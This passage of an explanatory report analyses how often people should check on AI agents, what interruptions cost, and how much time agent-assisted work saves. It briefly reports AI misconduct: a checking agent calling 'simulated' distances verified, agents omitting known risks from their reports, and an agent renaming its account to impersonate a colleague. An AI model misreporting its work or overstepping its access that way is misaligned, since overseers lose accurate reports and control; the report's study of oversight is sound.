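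The square root in the formula means that better agents don't reduce the need for check-ins as fast as one might expect:

| 50% horizon | Best interval | Checks and lost work per hour of task | Intervals in a task as long as the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 66 minutes | 9 minutes | about 5 |
| 10 hours | 93 minutes | 6 minutes | about 6 |
| 20 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes | 5 minutes | about 9 |
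| 40 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 minutes | about 13 |

Doubling the agent's horizon makes the interval between check-ins only 1.4 times as long. On a task of a given length, people can check in about 30% less often. But if they give the better agent tasks twice as long, each task needs about 40% more check-ins than before.

This calculation is also an illustration, and it depends on several assumptions. Errors arrive at a constant rate. Each check finds every error and shows where it began, so that people can keep the work done before it. The agent then continues from a sound state. Changing one assumption at a time, with a five-hour horizon, gives quite different intervals:

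| Assumption | Best interval |
|---|---|
| As above | 66 minutes |
| A check takes 20 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| All work since the last check has to be redone | 47 minutes |
| Each check finds an existing error only half the time | 38 minutes |
| An hour of lost work costs people only six minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |

The last row, in which a person only tells the agent to try again, supports leaving agents alone when tests detect failures and computing time is cheap, as in the Bun port. The second row matters for anyone who has to put other work aside for each check, because returning to that work also takes time.

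All of these intervals are in expert time. Agents typically work several times faster than people, so one that is four times as fast would do 66 minutes of expert work in about 16 minutes. A supervisor following the formula would then have to check nearly four times per hour of real time, which is another reason to check at natural stopping points or have software do the routine checks.

### Where errors enter and what would reach them

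Young's formula relies on each check finding the error and on the agent doing better after it returns to a sound state. Wang, Wen and colleagues (November 2026) give some evidence on both in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They traced the origins of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections, mostly of research questions and programming tasks.

In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error that led to the failure typically began 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, which found that errors occurred early and their symptoms appeared late.

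This is earlier than a constant error rate would suggest. If the tasks were as long as the agents' half-life, the typical fatal error would come about 42% of the way through. It would come at 18% only if the tasks were more than five half-lives long, and agents would almost never finish tasks that long. The start of a run, when agents settle on a plan and form their first beliefs about the task, seems especially risky. But the study's method exaggerates this, because it uses the earliest error that contributed to each failure. A run can also continue long after the fatal error, which makes the error seem earlier as a share of the run.

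In 42% of runs, the error was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it was a claim the agents had never looked up or verified. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 68 runs (72%), but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

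A check-in could therefore often have found the error, but only if the person looked at the plan and the sources behind it, because no problem was visible for most of the run. An early check on the plan also looks more valuable than the formula implies, since the formula spaces checks evenly.

Finding the error would not always have been enough. In 31% of runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response completely removed the false belief or bad plan behind it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief, then got stuck again in a different way. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it. This seriously weakens an analogy with computer crashes, where restarting from a saved state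 usually works. People have to correct the cause as well as discard the spoiled work.

Wang and colleagues also judged which remedies could have reached each error:

| Remedy | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files, pages or systems | 43% |
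| Rules that stop a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

The figure for human review is lower than supporters of regular check-ins might expect. However, the percentages are judgments about what each remedy could have detected and changed. No people took part in these runs, and nobody reran them with any of the remedies in place. The percentages still suggest that a clear brief and an automated reviewer could handle many errors before a person needs to step in. A single correction may not be enough, since a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure in 34 runs.

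Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' reasoning. In 26 of the 58 runs by one system in the larger collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had produced. Checking the agents' work more often wouldn't have prevented the filter from stopping the lead agent.

The study has other important limits. An AI model, Claude, did all the labeling, and no person has repeated the labeling on a sample. Claude's choice of step was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs, although the two labels answered slightly different questions. The runs were also short compared with those of current agents, which take hundreds of steps. In the larger collection, the median was 9 steps for one system and 33 for the other. The study also included only failures, so it can't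 show how often agents recover from an early error. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's label came later than the human one, the agents had repaired the earlier error and failed because of a different one.

None of the 95 runs made a hard-to-undo change outside its own test environment. Wang and colleagues describe another run, in a simulated software company, that did. The agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. The study also cites work on agents that repeat a payment after being sent back to an earlier state. A check before such an action is worth more than the formula implies, because the loss can go beyond the work done since the last check.

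### When quality drifts

A different approach treats failure as a gradual decline. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models a system of agents that handles many jobs over a long period, such as writing, reviewing and testing a stream of software changes. Its quality slowly falls as the work or the tools change. The *autonomy time* is how long it can run, on average, before quality drops below the required level. (Chen and colleagues use the same phrase for METR's time horizon, which is a different quantity.) In simplified form:

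Autonomy time = (best achievable quality − required quality − loss from complexity) / rate of decline

In Azevedo's example of a software workflow, the best achievable quality is 86% and the required quality is 75%. Complexity lowers the achievable quality by 4.6 percentage points to 81.4%, which leaves a margin of 6.4 points. Quality falls by 1.2 points per period, so people need to step in after about 5.3 periods. If the required quality were 80%, the margin would shrink to 1.4 points and they would have to step in after just over one period. If it were above 81.4%, no schedule of check-ins would be enough, and the company would need better agents, better reviewers or a simpler process.

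Halving the rate of decline doubles the autonomy time, whereas halving the error rate in Young's formula makes the interval between checks only about 1.4 times as long. Young's formula gives the interval that minimizes the combined loss from checks and spoiled work when errors are sudden, while Azevedo's gives the latest time to intervene when quality declines slowly. A company may need both, Young's for each long task and Azevedo's for the system as a whole.

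Azevedo tested the model mostly in simulations built on the same assumptions. Autonomy time shrank in proportion to the rate of decline, as predicted, but the formula overestimated its length by about 20%. Nobody has tested the model on a working system with real agents and reviewers.

Its most useful practical point is that companies wanting to check agents less often need to record how good the work was before anyone corrected it. At the review stage of the software example, 62% of the work was right before correction and 90% afterward. A manager who saw only the 90% might conclude that the agents needed less checking, even though the checking had raised the figure. In a separate simulation, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

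## What it costs to return to a task after an interruption

The formula for spacing check-ins counts only the minutes a person spends checking, so it would count the billing engineer's first approval as two minutes. But the engineer had probably started something else by then and had to pick it up again afterward. After the meeting, the engineer also had to reread the agent's log, and the agent had lost the answer about credit notes. People can check often if getting back into a task takes seconds. But if it takes ten minutes, a two-minute approval takes up twelve minutes of the person's time, and a few longer visits are better than many short ones.

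### Seconds in the laboratory

Psychologists measure the effect of an interruption by the *resumption lag*, the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the original task. *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) measured it in 96 students playing a planning game in which they supplied tanks and chose targets. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer replaced the game with a different task for 30 to 45 seconds. The students' first move after returning took 3.8 seconds on average, twice the 1.9 seconds they normally took between moves.

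The slowdown doesn't end with the first move. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, recorded 13,377 interruptions of the same game among 375 students. Response times fell smoothly over the first ten moves, or about 15 seconds, and the total delay came to four or five seconds. Their explanation is that remembering one part of a plan makes the next part easier to remember:

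Time for move p = F × e^(−(a + a² + … + a^(p−1)))

F is the time for the first move, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly each remembered part helps with the next. In the last block, the fitted averages were F = 3.84 seconds and a = 0.504. With these values, the second move takes 2.3 seconds, the third takes 1.8, and later ones settle at about 1.4. The extra time across all moves totals about four seconds, close to the measured delay.

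Interruptions of a few seconds add little time to a five-minute check, but they also cause mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave people a task that required keeping their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors just afterward, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other errors didn't increase. A supervisor halfway through a review checklist when another agent requests approval is doing a similar task and could easily skip an item.

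Longer and more demanding interruptions also slow people down more. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found this for interruptions of up to a minute. How much a warning helps is less clear. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found that people working on puzzles resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the break, but that changing what they saw on their return made it harder to pick up where they had left off. In the 2007 tank experiments, four extra seconds of warning saved only about one second.

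### Minutes in the office

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at an outsourcing company for about three days each. The workers spent an average of 11 minutes on one piece of work before switching, and interruptions ended 57% of these stretches. They returned to 77% of the interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

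Those 25 minutes are the time until people returned to the interrupted task, and in between they worked on more than two other things on average. The study didn't measure how long they then took to regain their concentration. Some did describe trouble resuming, including one worker who sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again.

The workers found interruptions helpful when they concerned the work at hand and disruptive when they didn't. A later experiment did not support this. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly students, answered emails as a company's human resources manager. A "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message, with questions about either human resources or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

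| Interruptions | Time on emails, excluding interruptions | Words per email | Stress (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 minutes | 31.5 | 6.9 |
| On the same topic | 20.3 minutes | 29.2 | 9.5 |
| On a different topic | 20.6 minutes | 30.2 | 9.1 |

People finished faster when interrupted and made no more errors. The topic of the questions made little difference to how long they took. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. The interrupted people also reported more frustration and effort after only about 20 minutes. Supervisors who make up time in the same way would probably read less of each agent's work, which would seem efficient at first but miss defects that turn up later.

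Programming is closer to what most supervisors of agents do. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, mostly from 2005. They counted a new session whenever a programmer had been inactive for at least 15 minutes, then measured how long the programmer took to make the first edit. Among sessions with any editing, this took less than a minute in only 10% and more than 30 minutes in about 30%. In a subset of sessions by 12 professional developers, the developer made the first edit without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7.5% of sessions.

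These figures set an upper limit on the time it takes to reload context. Some programmers were probably debugging, which is real work that can take half an hour before anyone changes a line. Others may have been starting something new. The software recorded only activity in the code editor, so a "break" could have been time spent searching online for a solution. When developers went back to the piece of code they had last edited, they made their first change within a minute 35% of the time.

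Many programmers prepare for interruptions by leaving themselves notes. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and DeLine, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume their work.

None of these studies involved AI agents. Students returned to the tank game exactly as they had left it, and programmers mostly returned to code they knew. An agent keeps working while its supervisor is away, so the supervisor has to find out what has changed as well as remember the plan. The few seconds measured in the laboratory are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the time a supervisor needs. However, a supervisor can often answer a narrow question without knowing the whole state of the task.

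A supervisor may also lose time twice, first getting into the agent's task and then getting back to other work. The 127 minutes in the billing example include ten minutes of context reloading but no time for the engineer to return to other work. If that return took five minutes after each of the agent's five stops, the total would rise to 152 minutes. Reloading also makes frequent checks less worthwhile. If each five-minute check requires another five minutes of reloading, the best interval between checks for an agent with a five-hour horizon rises from 66 minutes to 93.

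### What an agent loses when its context fills up

Agents lose context for a different reason. A language model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The window starts with the brief and the agent's general instructions, and each step adds more text, such as files the agent reads, commands it runs and test output. On a long task, the accumulated text eventually exceeds the limit. Performance can suffer even earlier, because relevant information becomes harder for the model to pick out as the history grows. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "context rot."

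The software around the model can deal with a full window in several ways, often in combination:

| Method | What the agent keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary of the earlier work, usually with the latest steps in full | Exact wording, reasons for decisions, and details that seemed minor at the time |
| Written notes | Whatever it saved to a file, if it rereads the file | Anything it didn't write down, or wrote down and never updated |
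| New session | The brief, the current files and any handover note | Failed attempts, and the reasons behind half-finished changes |

The billing agent could have avoided the mistake if it had saved the answer about credit notes to a file and reread it before changing the database. But notes can also preserve errors. If an agent writes down that a test passed when it didn't, it will have no reason to doubt the note in a later session.

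A larger context window postpones the problem but doesn't give an agent lasting memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish how much text a model can read at once from whether a system keeps information between sessions. An agent with a huge window can still start every session without any information from earlier ones. If it keeps good notes, an agent can work for days even with a small window.

An agent working from a summary that omits a requirement is in much the same position as one given the shortened instructions in Pu and colleagues' experiment. Those instructions roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's success on selected tool-use tasks. This suggests how much a missing requirement can reduce success, but it doesn't show how often summaries omit one.

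Starting a new session can even help if it gets a reliable record. Ma and colleagues at Alibaba built a system that gives each subtask to an agent with an empty context. A manager keeps a list of requirements, finished work and known facts, and uses it to assign the next subtask. When the agent finishes, a separate auditor inspects the actual files or screens without being able to change them. The manager marks an item complete only if the auditor confirms it, and the system discards the rest of the agent's history.

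The team compared this system with ordinary Claude Code, using the same model in both. On WeaveBench, a benchmark of 114 tasks that combine several kinds of software, the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.0% to 34.3% on 34 desktop tasks. These gains come from both fresh contexts and independent checking, so they can't all be attributed to the restarts. But they show that an agent can discard most of its history and still do better, provided that what it keeps is accurate.

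### What agents leave out of their reports

People returning to a task usually rely on the agent's own reports, and a new agent session may do the same. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) measured how much of a task's state someone could learn from these reports. The study used 37 coding tasks from real software projects. In each, an agent investigated a fault, repaired it, tested the repair and then assessed the remaining risks, reporting to the user as it went.

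At the end of each stage, a language model picked out facts from the full record of the agent's work, such as failures, decisions and risks, and turned them into questions. Another model then tried to answer the same questions from different material. After filtering, there were 4,799 questions:

| What the reader could see | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| A structured summary only | 45.2% |
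| All the agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agent itself answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. It still had the information but hadn't put it in its reports. In one case, an agent repairing Django, a widely used program for building websites, noticed that some users who changed their password might later see a server error on another device instead of being logged out, but its reports never explained this.

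Even on the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, readers could answer 57.1% of the questions from the final reports, compared with 91.9% from the full record. A supervisor might not need all of those facts, so Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether a sample of the questions was relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the questions that both models considered relevant, the gap was still 36 points.

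Two people examined a sample of the missing information and judged that the reports had mentioned 55 to 59% of it, by weight, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding only a mention of a missing fact didn't help, while adding the evidence behind it raised the score by about 19 points. Rewriting the reports at the same length, with access to the full record, raised it by only about eight points, so longer reports may be necessary.

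The readers in this study were models. A person who knows the project might infer more from a report, or might read it less carefully. The tasks also weren't a random sample. Still, the gap was between 39 and 49 points with each of three coding agents, so it isn't specific to one product.

The reports averaged about 6,600 characters, or roughly five minutes of reading at an ordinary pace. The terminal history averaged about 25,500 characters, or about 18 minutes. A supervisor who reads only the report misses nearly half of what happened, and one who reads the terminal history still misses about a quarter. Asking the agent specific questions would usually be more efficient, since it answers most of them correctly, but the supervisor has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

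### One person, several agents

The cost of returning to a task matters most to someone who runs several agents at once, because every visit means leaving one task and entering another. Researchers studied this problem with robots two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define *neglect time* as how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time*, which they treat as part of a broader "interaction effort," is how long a person needs to get it working well again. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can keep working:

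Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 40 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can run, is 45 / 5 = 9, because the person can spend five minutes with each of the other eight agents while the first one works. If every visit also takes five minutes of context reloading, the interaction time doubles and fan-out falls to 50 / 10 = 5, even though the agents are just as capable as before.

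The formula assumes that an agent keeps working while the person attends to it. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If agents are idle during the visit, this method gives eight agents working at any moment without the reloading and four with it.

To get back to nine agents, each would have to work alone for 80 minutes instead of 40. Even that assumes that catching up on 80 minutes of work takes no longer than catching up on 40. If people need one minute of reloading for every eight minutes they were away, longer autonomy helps much less:

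| Time an agent can work alone | Fan-out if reloading always takes 5 minutes | Fan-out if reloading takes 1 minute per 8 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 80 minutes | 9 | 6.3 |
| 160 minutes | 17 | 7.4 |
| 320 minutes | 33 | 8.1 |

In the last column, fan-out never reaches nine, however long the agents can work alone. The one-in-eight rate is only an assumption, but fan-out has a limit whenever reloading time grows in proportion to the time away. Better reports could raise that limit by lowering the rate, while more reading at each visit would raise the rate and lower the limit. If a supervisor spent 18 minutes on the terminal history at every visit, fan-out would be less than three for agents that work alone for 40 minutes.

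Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula by having people guide simulated robots through mazes. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, people kept 5.1 moving, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. A smaller display made the state of the task harder to see, because people had to scroll around the maze, and the effort per robot rose by 25 to 46%.

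In their first attempt to measure neglect time, researchers let robots run without people and timed how long each one made progress. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone in practice. People stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. A time horizon measured without people could similarly mislead a manager planning how many agents to give each employee.

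Faster robots also needed attention more often. When one type moved five times as fast, fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate) fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The same should apply to AI agents, because a faster model reaches its next question or mistake sooner. Total output can still rise, as it did in the mazes, where a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the smaller number of fast robots covered more ground overall.

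All these numbers are upper limits, because they assume that people attend to each robot the moment it needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

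In their simulations, accounting for waiting time cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Even with highly automated drones that needed people only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Cuts of 67% and 36% would reduce nine agents to about three and six, respectively. Coding agents can say when they need help, which should make some problems easier to notice, but an agent won't ask for help when it is confidently doing the wrong thing.

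Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under the basic formula, the supervisor is busy all the time. Limiting that to 70% would reduce the number of agents one supervisor can handle from nine to six, or from five to three.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) first studied 14 developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. They found it burdensome to coordinate and monitor their sessions, and had to recover context after interruptions. The researchers then built a tool to help and had 16 developers complete similar coding tasks with and without it. Participants said that the tool made it easier to recover context and that they could comfortably supervise more sessions with it. These self-reports support the idea that reloading context limits fan-out, but they don't show whether the limit is closer to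 five or nine.

Some people supervise far more agents than the formula seems to allow, as Sumner did with 64 copies of Claude on the Bun port. He corrected their shared instructions instead of correcting each agent separately, so a single correction could reach every agent in a loop. That works when the agents are doing much the same job, but someone supervising 64 unrelated tasks would have to reload a different context for each one.

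## How much human time agent-assisted work takes

People save less time by delegating when they have to write briefs, review and repair the work, and get back into the task. Estimates of the net effect range from a 19% loss of time to a thirteenfold gain. Part of this range is explained by how much models improved between the earliest study and the latest. But the studies also counted different things as human time, and some of the most quoted figures don't measure human time.

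### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar tasks) from large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

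Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2 to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The trial counted the working time that developers reported, including time spent on changes after another person reviewed the code, but not the reviewers' time. It therefore measured how long developers took to produce code that demanding projects accept, which few later studies have done.

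Lijo reanalyzed the data and found that AI added 24% to total hours. The 19% describes the typical issue, while the 24% gives long issues more weight. Developers spent 14.9 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, though the difference could be due to chance. The slowdown is also uncertain because the study had so few developers, and one of Lijo's methods for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero. Nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

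Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and somewhat more time idle. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. On an issue that would take 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 15 minutes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

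These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects well, the code averaged over a million lines, and much of what a newcomer would need to know wasn't written down. Becker and colleagues think AI could have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They had asked developers to split up any issue that would take more than two hours, so the trial provides no evidence about delegating a day's or a week's work. The result is best treated as historical, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of only about an hour.

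### Why the repeat was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 issues, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per issue by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

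METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among the developers who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had not submitted some issues because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

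If developers hold back issues that AI would speed up, the trial understates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten issues that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes each and makes no difference to the other six, so the ten issues take seven hours with AI, a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back two of the four that AI speeds up, the remaining eight issues take six and a half hours instead of eight, a saving of only 19%.

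Other problems arose after issues were randomly assigned. One developer completed none of the issues that had to be done without AI. Some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. The trial's method of measuring time worked best when a developer did one task at a time, which agents had made less common.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more. METR's later uplift pilot gave everyone the same task, so people couldn't choose their issues. But it compared a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI.

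### Estimating the saving from transcripts

Amy Deng at METR tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. She analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of METR's technical staff, and calculated:

Time savings factor = estimated time without AI / active human time with AI

Deng measured active time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. One model then condensed the transcript, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed without AI. GPT-5 was instructed to count only successful work and to leave out abandoned requests, agent setup, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

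The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human estimates. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and were too high more often than too low.

This method misses some of the work people do when they aren't messaging the agent. Suppose the billing engineer had written the brief in a separate document and typed only four messages to the agent: the brief, the answer about credit notes, the correction and the instruction to restart. If each message fell in a different window, the method would count 40 minutes, and with an estimate of four hours without AI, the savings factor would be six. The job actually took 127 minutes of people's time, so the factor should be only 1.9. Most of the difference comes from writing the brief and the 45-minute final review, when the engineer typed nothing to the agent.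 The method can also overcount, because a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

People who ran more agents at once had higher savings factors. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents while at least one was active, or 2.7 counting the helpers those agents launched. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 main agents. Deng thinks working with several agents may substantially raise the saving, and that METR's trials may have understated it because developers worked on one issue at a time. But with only seven people, we can't tell whether the extra agents caused the saving, since the person who used the most may also have had the most suitable work. Even that person ran far fewer agents than the five to nine in the earlier fan-out example.

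Deng calls her estimates a soft upper bound on how much more productive people became, partly because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who spends four hours on coding that goes four times as fast, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten, does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, or 2.5 times as much for the day. The seven also did work they specialized in, so they would have needed less time without AI than the typical experienced engineer whose time GPT-5 estimated.

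A further reason is that AI changes what people choose to do. Of eight code changes that one employee reviewed for the study, the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose a tool would take ten hours to build by hand and takes one hour with AI. The savings factor is ten, but if the tool is worth only two hours of the person's ordinary work, the real gain is a factor of two. The bound is "soft" because someone could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, although Deng doubts that any of the seven did.

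The AI usage survey that METR (2026) published in May found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed.

### A day's output measured in unaided hours

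Epoch AI, a research group, adapted Deng's method in 2026 to study finished code. It examined the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each accepted change without AI. Epoch divided the middle estimate evenly among the days when people had saved work toward that change.

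In the second half of 2025, about 1% of these working days produced at least 24 hours' worth of unaided work. The share rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth rose from about 7% to 25%. (The figures for spring 2025 were 2% and 15%, but they cover only 101 days.)

A day's output that would take a person more than 24 hours to produce alone strongly suggests that AI helped. How much time it saved is less clear because Epoch didn't know how long anyone worked. If an engineer produced 24 hours' worth of code in an eight-hour day, the savings factor would be three, but in a 14-hour day it would be 1.7. The data also include only days with saved work, so days spent planning or reviewing may be missing.

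The estimates are rough, since for the typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The rising trend is more convincing than the absolute figures, although it could partly reflect longer code rather than more useful code.

### From more code to faster research

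Some of the largest figures come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that sharply reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

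Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's first time-horizon paper, estimated in July 2026 how much research the extra code was worth. His calculation is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. He used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which a researcher's output depends on both code and everything else the researcher does:

Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

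Here β is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, the researcher's output grows by a factor of M^β. If β is 1/2 and M is 8, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa then varied how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over most plausible values. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, the amount of code could at most double, because eliminating all coding time would only double the time for everything else. An eightfold rise in code is therefore hard to reconcile with fixed proportions, unless much of the new code is of little use.

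When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI also makes code wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the uplift would be between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa kept β at one half, though he was unsure of it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

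Anthropic's staff estimated a larger gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this applies to the whole job, AI would have to be as useful as making every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely, and Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat less than fourfold.

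In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model by October reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

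METR collected the October polls while investigating how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, its staff concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a podcast on the findings, Luisa Rodriguez describes Toby Ord's objection that a single, much larger training run explains part of the jump in test scores. Accounting for that run would reduce the speedup in those scores to about 1.4 times.

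A company's progress can speed up much less than its researchers do because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Pace of progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

With computing power held constant, a researcher uplift of 2.8 speeds up progress only about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. A company could therefore be producing eight times as much code and 2.8 times as much research per person while progressing about 1.8 times as fast.

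None of these figures measures how much time people spent supervising agents. Researchers who produce 2.8 times as much could be spending most of their day or very little of it checking AI's work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Repairing code that passes its tests

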